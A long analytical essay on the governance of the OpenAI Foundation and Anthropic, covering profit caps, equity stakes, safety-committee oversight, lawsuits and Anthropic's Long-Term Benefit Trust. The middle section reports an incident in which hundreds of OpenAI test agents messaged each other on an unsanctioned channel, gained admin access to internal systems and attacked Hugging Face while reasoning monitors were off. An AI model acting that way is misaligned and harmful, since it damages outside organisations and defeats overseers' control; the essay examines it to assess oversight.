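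If most Foundation directors come to think mainly as company directors, the Class N shares will protect management rather than the mission. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit during Musk's takeover bid in February 2025, and that the *Financial Times* described such rights as a common way to entrench founders. The shares can keep out a greedy bidder whether the board serves humanity or its chief executive. That choice is up to the directors, whom no outsider elects.

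### What the profit cap was worth

The caps limited how much each investor could receive. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Anything the company earned beyond that would go to others with a claim on it, and then to the nonprofit once every investor and employee had reached the limit.

If these capped claims total *C*, the company is eventually worth *V*, and the capped claimants are paid first, the nonprofit receives nothing until *V* exceeds *C*, and *V* − *C* after that. With ordinary shares, it receives 0.26*V* whether or not *V* exceeds *C*. The shares are better for the nonprofit when 0.26*V* is greater than *V* − *C*, or equivalently when *V* is less than *C*/0.74.

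OpenAI has not published the details of its caps, so outsiders cannot calculate *C*. The next table assumes that *C* was $370 billion, as an illustration and not an estimate. With that figure, the break-even point is $500 billion, which was roughly OpenAI's value when the restructuring closed.

| Company's eventual value | Nonprofit's share with caps (*C* assumed to be $370 billion) | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the equity |
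|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $30 billion | $104 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $520 billion |

The nonprofit gave up most of its reward from extraordinary results in exchange for protection if results are modest. If *C* was $1 trillion, the shares are better than the old terms until OpenAI's value reaches $1.35 trillion. If *C* was $200 billion, they are better only up to about $270 billion, a value OpenAI had passed well before the deal closed.

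Even a small chance that the company becomes extremely valuable can make the old claim worth more than the shares. Suppose the company will end up worth either $400 billion or $2 trillion, with *C* still at $370 billion. The old claim and the shares have the same expected value if the chance of $2 trillion is 1 in 16. At 1 in 4, the old claim would be worth $430 billion on average and the shares $208 billion. A charity might still prefer the shares, because it has programs to run and would not want to depend entirely on one result.

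These sums leave out the nonprofit's reported 2% stake in the old company, which would add a little to the column with caps. They also leave out AGI, which might add much more, since investors had no claim to its benefits under the old terms. But OpenAI needed new money, and each new investor would have added to *C*. If it had raised another $100 billion with a cap of 10 times, *C* would have grown by $1 trillion, and the nonprofit's share of a $2 trillion company would have fallen to $630 billion. New investment would also dilute a stake in ordinary shares. Selling $100 billion of new stock in a company worth $500 billion would reduce a 26% stake to about 22%, or $433 billion of the $2 trillion.

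### The right to further shares

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. OpenAI says the Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and more the further the price exceeds that target. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of shares.

A tenfold rise from the closing valuation means a company worth about $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new stock in the meantime, so the warrant would pay nothing at $2 trillion, the highest value in the table. The warrant helps when the nonprofit gave up most, but it cannot make up the whole difference. If the company reached $10 trillion with *C* unchanged, the old claim would be worth $9.63 trillion, and the Foundation would need to own 96% of the company to match it.

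The warrant has some value now because the target might be reached. The Foundation's tax filing valued its rights to OpenAI shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025 and its existing equity at another $140.2 billion, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same figures. The 26% stake does not include the share rights, so not all of the $167 billion is shares the Foundation already owns.

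### Was it a fair exchange?

OpenAI's best argument for the restructuring is that it gives the nonprofit money sooner. The nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and its claim to profits above the caps might have paid nothing for decades. Taylor says it now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation promised to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and technical defenses against AI's dangers. If those dangers are close, a few billion dollars spent on defenses in the next five years could do more good than a trillion dollars after the damage is done.

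The company also argues that the exchange made it more valuable by letting it raise money that capped investors would not have provided. This could be right even for the largest values in the table. If the company reaches $2 trillion with ordinary shares and would have reached only $500 billion with caps, the Foundation ends up with $520 billion instead of $130 billion. But with *C* at $370 billion, the exchange leaves the nonprofit better off in this example only if the caps would have kept the company below $890 billion, less than half of the $2 trillion.

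Critics can point out that the caps were meant for a future in which AGI produced so much wealth that leaving it to one company's investors would be dangerous or unjust. In that future, the Foundation would once have received nearly all of OpenAI's value. It would now get about a quarter, plus whatever the warrant adds. Altman argues that many companies will build AGI, so no single one will collect that much. If he is right, the nonprofit gave up little, but if OpenAI or any one rival pulls far ahead, the public will have lost its claim in the situation the caps were meant for.

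Not For Private Gain set a fair test. By that test, the price was good if the shares and the warrant together were worth about as much as the old claim, judged by the financial projections OpenAI had shown to investors. Otherwise, the deal was a loss for the public. Applying the test requires the caps, the projections and the terms of the warrant, and OpenAI has published none of them. Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's announcement explains how the 26% figure was reached. In the memorandum, the attorney general relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit.

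The nonprofit got a much better price than people first expected. In January 2025, the press reported a stake of about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the closing valuation of $500 billion, those percentages would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion, so at least $35 billion of the final $130 billion came from a larger share rather than the company's growth. Pressure from the attorneys general probably helped. Musk's offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit may have helped too, because it made a price of $30 billion hard to defend.

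The form of payment could also affect the Foundation's judgment about safety. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant's 15-year deadline rewards speed, which could influence the committee when it decides whether to release a model. The old claim also rewarded enormous success but had no deadline. The effect on any one decision is likely to be small, since a three-month delay uses less than 2% of the term. It would be larger near the end of the term if the share price were just short of the target and a new model seemed likely to raise the price.

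## Has OpenAI's nonprofit used its powers since October 2025?

On 12 May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. His testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit has used the power over safety it kept in the restructuring. Coincidentally, OpenAI's AI agents began exchanging messages that day on a channel they were not supposed to have, and two months later hundreds of them broke into another company.

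### The committee's two requests

Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in its September update. Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

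A committee that is doing its job might well behave like this. A building inspector can delay a hotel's opening as effectively by asking for a missing fire certificate as by ordering the hotel to stay shut, and with less conflict.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. His words could describe a two-day wait for a test report or a three-month delay over a biological weapons risk. Some or all of the requests may also predate the restructuring, because the committee already had its authority in September 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. Kolter testified under oath, but OpenAI was the defendant, and showing that the nonprofit's control was real helped its case.

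Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can overrule that decision, but it depends heavily on facts that the company's own staff have gathered.

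In September 2026 the coalition noted that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it still did not mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to stop a release. It also lacked safeguards for models at the "Critical" level of danger, which OpenAI had planned to add before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached this level in cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

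OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it would update the framework and adopt new safeguards. The coalition complains that the company was improvising rules it should already have had. The committee deserves the same criticism. Keeping its rules up to date is a small thing to ask of a company, so a committee that could not get OpenAI to do it, or did not ask, would probably struggle to win a dispute in which the company had more to lose.

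### The Hugging Face incident

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models. Some employees noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to one of these tests and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

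About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. The monitors OpenAI uses to check its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

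OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the company's investigation afterward, but nothing else is known about the committee's part. As of September, the coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the messages in May, the advice in June or the decision to resume testing in July.

The incident showed that the nonprofit's powers don't fully cover the work they are meant to control. The models caused the damage before release, when the committee's authority is least clear. The mission-only rule for safety decisions applies to directors, but employees, probably several levels below the board, let the test continue. The rule could affect such a decision only if staff had to report certain events to directors. For example, the committee could require OpenAI to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, and to phone the committee's chair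 before restarting it.

The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of incidents like this one. That goes a little further than the evidence, because a bad accident doesn't show that directors gave weight to profit. Engineers at a charity could also misread a warning sign. The coalition acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. But the trouble at OpenAI built up over two months, and a committee that oversees how the company develops models should have had a way to hear about it in that time.

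### New directors

The Foundation has used its power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run banks, joined the boards of the Foundation and the company. Both banks are OpenAI customers, and the company features them on its website.

Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September, sits only on the Foundation's board and, like Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings without a vote. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics in October, says the Foundation appointed him "at the last minute" and suggests it was a public relations move, but OpenAI had about six weeks left before the memorandum's deadline. The critics may be right about the motive, because the Hugging Face incident was still in the news. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, Christiano can read a model's test results critically.

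But he and Kolter cannot do much by themselves. If removing someone from the company's board took a simple majority of the Foundation's 11 directors, the two would need votes from four colleagues, all of whom also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did.

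### Alleged conflicts of interest

The report card also alleges "a pattern of self-dealing", based largely on documents from the Musk trial. About two months after signing the memorandum with California, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares. OpenAI has also been negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion. Altman's holdings in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion.

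A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

The report card describes these deals without giving OpenAI's side. Owning part of a supplier is not a breach of duty by itself, and a company that buys as much as OpenAI does will often deal with firms its leaders invested in years ago. It would be a breach if, for example, Altman had pushed through a contract that disinterested directors would have refused. Checking this would require the minutes showing who stepped aside from the decision, and competing suppliers' offers. According to the coalition, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy either, so outsiders can't tell what its directors were supposed to do.

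The Foundation could ask for those records itself, and remove any of the company's directors who put their own investments first.

### Staff for oversight, staff for grants

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and in September it still had no chief executive. Its announced hires have mostly been for grantmaking. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the "AI resilience" program, which the Foundation describes as support for technical solutions that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research, runs the life sciences program.

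The coalition found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to request engineers from OpenAI, and the company may be lending them to the committee without announcing it. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some reason to worry at the Musk trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His answer was accurate for a question about research, but it left out the nonprofit's power to stop the company from releasing a model.

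Far more is known about the grants. EconoTimes reports that the Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing. This keeps the Foundation on course to meet the target it announced in March of spending at least $1 billion within a year.

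A billion dollars looks small next to the Foundation's wealth. It is 0.6% of the $167 billion at which the Foundation valued its OpenAI holdings. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year. If that rule applied to the Foundation, it would have to spend more than $8 billion a year. At its recent pace of about $1.5 billion a year, it would need almost 17 years to spend the $25 billion it promised.

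The Foundation has reasonable excuses. Almost all its wealth is shares in an unlisted company, which are harder to sell than a normal endowment's investments. A charity that spends billions before it has staff will also waste much of the money. But the coalition points out that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, grants for defenses against AI's dangers will do much less good in 2040 than they would now.

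The coalition also worries that charitable money could pay for things that benefit the company. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their businesses. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies give the federal government 5% of their shares. It has not said whether its own contribution would come from newly issued shares or from existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied them all, it would bear the full cost instead of sharing it with the company's other investors.

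### The missing mission report

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was due around the end of October 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists revised rules for model behavior from 29 October and a community safety report from 30 October. These documents may contain some of the information an annual report would, but they are not an account of how the company has served its mission.

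OpenAI could argue that a report on its first full year has to wait until the year ends. If that is right, a delay of a few weeks matters little. The report's content will matter more, and Ebrahim (2026) notes that the board decides what to include.

The coalition has asked when OpenAI told the committee about each safety incident, whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, and how many people and how much money the committee has for its work. It also wants confirmation that the Foundation's power over the board and the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing. OpenAI could answer most of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker.

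### How far to trust the scorecards

Both scorecards come from campaigners who opposed the restructuring or consider it a mistake, but they are not equally useful. Not For Private Gain assessed each of 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, usually because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated OpenAI partially compliant on one, the protection of teenagers and others, and "potentially noncompliant" on three, and left three undecided. Strikingly for a critic, it found no definite breach.

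In its November 2025 Not For Private Gain update, the coalition also called the final deal "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan, though it still held that the restructuring was contrary to the charitable mission. This partial praise makes its criticism more credible. The coalition left several points undecided, and OpenAI has since acted on one of them by appointing Christiano in time, but it did not issue a mission report by the anniversary.

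*OpenAI Report Card* reads more like a case against OpenAI than an assessment. It says that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put the mission ahead of profit, and that the past year has proved this. Under the heading of AI safety, it accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but the coalition's table confirms that the restructuring changed only a summary of the Foundation's mission, not the legal mission itself. The report card's facts about directors and contracts are useful, but its headings are worth checking against the text below them.

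It also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, including its Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face incident. Companies reorganize for many reasons, and the staff may have continued the same work elsewhere. A committee responsible for safety practices ought to be able to explain why the teams were dissolved and whether their work continued.

### California's lawsuit

In May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, the Economic Security Project called on California Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI and assess whether the Foundation's governance gave enough independent oversight. Bonta opened an investigation after the attack and sued on 16 November, but he did not base the case on the agreement.

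The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It relies on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it monitored its tests. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the community, and the state says OpenAI's testing has become such a danger. Neither claim depends on OpenAI's charitable mission, so the state could bring similar claims against a company without one.

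According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The regular meetings that the memorandum requires evidently did not give Bonta the information he wanted.

The state wants a court order making OpenAI end the danger and give up any profits it made from the alleged violations. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 between them. Counting every customer who saw a misleading statement could produce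 a far larger sum. The court order matters most for safety because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said the company took such behavior seriously and had worked constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He has a point about the industry, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But if OpenAI made misleading statements about its own safeguards, other companies' accidents do not excuse them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

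Bonta probably chose these laws for practical reasons. To win a case about charitable duty, he might have to prove what directors knew and why they acted, which is harder than proving that a statement was misleading or a test was dangerous. But his choice limits what the lawsuit can show about OpenAI's structure. In his newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety". That comes very close to accusing its directors of breaking the mission-only rule, but he has not asked a court to decide whether they did.

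Naming the Foundation does not mean that the state has accused it of neglecting its oversight. The complaint's introduction refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", and the Florida Attorney General had named both in a separate suit in June. If a court ordered the Foundation to pay penalties, the money would presumably come from its charitable assets.

### What the committee knew

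Kolter's two requests and Christiano's appointment are signs that oversight works, at least for releases and the composition of the board. The evidence of failure is stronger in OpenAI's testing of its models, where warning signs accumulated for weeks, the monitors were off, and the company learned about its agents' attack from the victim. The missing mission report is a smaller failure, but it makes the others harder to judge.

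How badly the nonprofit failed depends on facts OpenAI has not disclosed. If nobody told the committee about the suspicious activity, the directors lacked information, much as the old board said it did in 2023, and the remedy is a duty to report such events at once. If the committee knew and let the tests resume, it misjudged the danger and might need different members or more expert staff. If the committee asked for stricter controls and the company did not apply them in time, that would be the most serious case for the stewardship claim, because it would mean that OpenAI's managers could ignore the nonprofit on the one subject where it is supposed to have final authority.

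The lawsuit may provide an answer. As a defendant, the Foundation will probably have to hand over documents about the incident, including any warnings its committee received, unless the case settles or otherwise ends early.

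## Who controls Anthropic after its stock market listing?

Two small groups control who sits on Anthropic's board. The company has no charity above it like the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint every OpenAI director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a general shareholder vote fills the other three seats. Anthropic's seven founders hold a majority of that vote, so investors who bought shares in the November 2026 listing can vote but cannot outvote them.

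The Trust formally controls the board, but its ability to use that control against the founders depends on rules that Anthropic has changed several times and only partly published.

### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

In 2023 Anthropic justified the Trust with an argument from economics. Customers, suppliers and employees deal with a company directly, so they can demand prices and terms that reflect how its conduct affects them. The general public has no contract with the company and cannot bargain over risks such as an attack planned with an AI model. Economists call these effects on outsiders externalities, and Anthropic thought AI might create larger ones than any earlier technology. Directors answer to stockholders and are often paid in shares, so they have little reason to look after anyone else.

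Anthropic's answer was to create "a different kind of stockholder". It amended its certificate of incorporation to add Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. This stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic said the Trust might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else.

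The Trust was to choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, Anthropic's outside lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. It said that young companies work best when they have few people to consult, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested design.

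Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. Under the 2023 rules, they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before choosing. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who neglects the work, but a trustee who takes an unpopular stand could also lose her seat within months if her colleagues would rather avoid a quarrel with the company.

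The trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. The company must also notify the Trust before certain major steps. Under the certificate in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to a blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

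### The stockholders' way out

The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which was normally required. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and argued that people rarely get something so new right on the first try. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats.

Critics soon asked whether the Trust was powerless. Anthropic had not disclosed the size of the required supermajority, published the trust agreement, or shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The criticism was fair, but missing information could not establish that the Trust was weak. If the threshold was 60% and a handful of investors held most of the stock, those investors might have been able to end the arrangement. If it was 90%, the founders or a couple of large investors could have protected the Trust by refusing to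 agree.

Some critics also worried about a clause that lets the company, and large stockholders who have held their shares long enough, enforce the trust agreement. This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because a purpose trust needs someone to enforce it. Stockholders could use the clause to make the trustees obey the agreement, but not to stop an appointment that the agreement allows.

The pre-listing certificate, which the blogger loops examined, contained no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. The Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the Trust consented. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still not public on 7 October 2026. A separate voting agreement that the Trust appears to have signed was not public either. The blogger speculated that the voting agreement may oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Anthropic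 could settle the question by publishing the text.

### Five weeks with a majority

The Trust was slow to fill its seats. Anthropic originally planned for it to elect a first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, joined only in 2024. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an account based on the final prospectus, reports that by February 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats.

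The Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to loops's analysis, the Trust's other three appointees were Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Anthropic's announcement about Liddell did not mention the Trust, so loops inferred that the Trust had chosen him from who had chosen the other directors.

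Kreps resigned on 22 May, which ended the majority after a little over five weeks. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the stockholders' three directors could win any ordinary vote if they agreed.

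The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the empty seat, but it had not done so by early October. Good candidates for such a board are scarce, and many have conflicts of interest. There is also no sign that the two halves of the board disagreed about anything important that summer. But the trustees lacked the majority that was supposed to be their main power during most of Anthropic's preparations to list its shares and rewrite its certificate.

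Only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained by October. The other trustees that month were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. The fifth seat was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had welcomed as an expert in law and international affairs, was no longer a trustee. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

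The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees built his reputation in it. This matters less than it would on a committee that reviews test results, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors. A trustee who ran a central bank through a financial crisis may be good at resisting pressure. But he depends on the company's staff, and on the outside reviews the Trust can now request, to know when a model is dangerous enough to justify a fight.

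### What changed with the listing

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders control of most votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* attributed this to Dario Amodei owning only about 2% of the company. With ordinary shares alone, he and the other founders would have held a small minority of the votes.

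The new certificate solves this problem for them with a single Class F share. Anthropic now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, public investors and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
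| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The founders have more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the company's outstanding stock but have no general votes, so the founders' Class A shares carry at least a sixth of all Class A votes. Together with the Class F share, this gives the founders about 59% of the general vote.

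A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears if fewer than three founders belong to their joint company for 90 days. The public would then elect three directors, and the Trust, whose share has no expiry date, would still elect four.

Founder control reduced investors' power more than the Trust's. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and preferred stockholders elected one. The founders now decide who fills all three seats, so outside investors have lost the seat elected by preferred stockholders.

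The Trust's control of four of the seven board seats is less secure than it appears. Zinner notes that one of the four requires additional approval. The nominating committee of Anthropic's board can send certain Trust choices to a staff vote, and the trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. The committee's membership therefore matters, and Nasdaq's rules let Anthropic, as a "controlled company", fill it with people who are not independent of management.

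Some press accounts credit the Trust with powers it doesn't have. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic said when it announced Bernanke's appointment that the trustees advise its leaders on critical decisions. To stop a decision, however, the trustees need directors who will vote against it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

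Suppliers can influence Anthropic through their contracts. Seven companies bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the listing, and five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general votes, but their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner finds no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on the company. Anthropic also has less reason to fear such pressure for now, because it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, more than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026.

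### Could the Trust replace the chief executive?

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model, but the trustees believe its tests missed a serious danger. They ask him to wait, he refuses, and they decide Anthropic needs a new chief executive.

If the trustees decide about directors by majority vote, as they do about new trustees, three of the four now in office must agree. Three votes would also be enough if the fifth seat were filled, so the vacancy makes it harder for the Trust to act.

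The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, because only the board can. They have to persuade the directors they elected, who are not obliged to obey them. A director who thinks the trustees have misread the test results can and should vote to keep him.

The next table assumes that the three directors from the general vote all support him.

| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
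| All four Trust directors agree | 4 | 3 | He goes |
| One Trust director disagrees | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| One Trust director disagrees and the chief executive stays out of the meeting | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| One Trust seat is vacant | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| One Trust seat is vacant and the chief executive stays out of the meeting | 3 | 2 | He goes |

The Trust would need all of its votes to remove the chief executive, because a tied motion fails for lack of a majority. He wouldn't need the tie-breaking vote he had before the listing, and he could hardly have used it in a decision about his own job.

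A vacancy also gives his supporters a way to prevent the vote. Unless Anthropic's own rules set a lower number, Delaware law lets its board act only if a majority of directors attend, which means four. The four Trust directors can meet that requirement on their own, but if one of their seats were empty, the other side could block a decision by not attending.

If one of its directors refused to dismiss the chief executive, the Trust could remove that director and appoint someone who agreed with it. This is the Trust's strongest power, and the founders have no vote on it. But the appointment could fail if the seat was the one that needs additional approval, or if the nominating committee sent the Trust's choice to the staff and they rejected it. The Trust would then have three directors and a vacancy, and the vote would be tied. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the Trust if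 the employees join them, and a disputed seat is one way this might happen.

It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Most know the founders, but few know the trustees. At OpenAI in 2023, almost all the staff sided with the chief executive against a board that had not explained itself. Anthropic's trustees could publish the test results that worried them, or at least show the results to the staff. That might persuade employees who joined the company because they feared dangerous AI. But a delayed release would probably lower the value of the employees' shares.

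The founders could respond by trying to change the Trust itself. Suppose the trust agreement still lets a supermajority of stockholders do this, with an illustrative threshold of 75%. If the Class F share counts toward that threshold, the founders start with about 59% of the votes and need about 39% of the rest, which they might well get with the help of employees and a few investment funds. If it doesn't count, they need about 70% of the Class A votes they don't already own, so they would have to convince most of the market that the Trust was wrong.

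They could also resign. If five of the seven left their joint company, the Class F share would vanish after 90 days and nobody could outvote the Trust on the board. But by then Anthropic might have lost the people who know how to build its models.

A mass departure of staff would be more expensive to arrange than it was at OpenAI, where Microsoft expected to pay about $25 billion to hire everyone. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's employees at about $232 billion. A rival would have to match only the part they would lose by leaving, but even a fifth of the total would be about $46 billion. Anthropic's staff also have less reason to worry about their savings. In 2023 OpenAI's employees were waiting for a private share sale that the crisis put in doubt, whereas employees and others at Anthropic could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, according to Bercea's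 *Anthropic IPO*. The share price might fall after a dismissal, but they could still sell on the open market.

Shareholders could sue the directors who voted for dismissal, but Delaware's courts would probably defer to the directors' decision if they were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

### The argument over divided control

Anthropic's best defense of this structure is that no single group can do whatever it likes. The founders cannot fill a majority of the board, the trustees cannot run the business, and public investors and suppliers control neither the board nor the business. A bidder could not simply buy out the shareholders at a high price and drop the mission, because the founders' votes and the Trust's directors would both be obstacles.

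Founders often keep control when their companies list. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures in Lichtenberg's article. Anthropic's founders are unusual in having most of the votes but not the right to choose most of the directors. The company disclosed the arrangement to buyers, warning in its filing that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

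In 2023 Anthropic called the Trust's design an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others. An experiment may reasonably include a way to undo it, because an arrangement nobody could change would be dangerous if the trustees proved incompetent or a single faction captured the Trust.

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who compared mission guardians with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, thinks that danger is real. He told Fortune (2026) that those directors could do "whatever they wanted", even if it hurt the brand's owner, and that nobody could easily remove them. A stockholder override and a staff vote are sensible precautions against trustees like that, but they would work just as well against trustees who were right about a danger and unpopular for saying so. If Anthropic uses these measures to reassure investors, it also gives the founders and staff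 a better chance of stopping the Trust when it is being careful.

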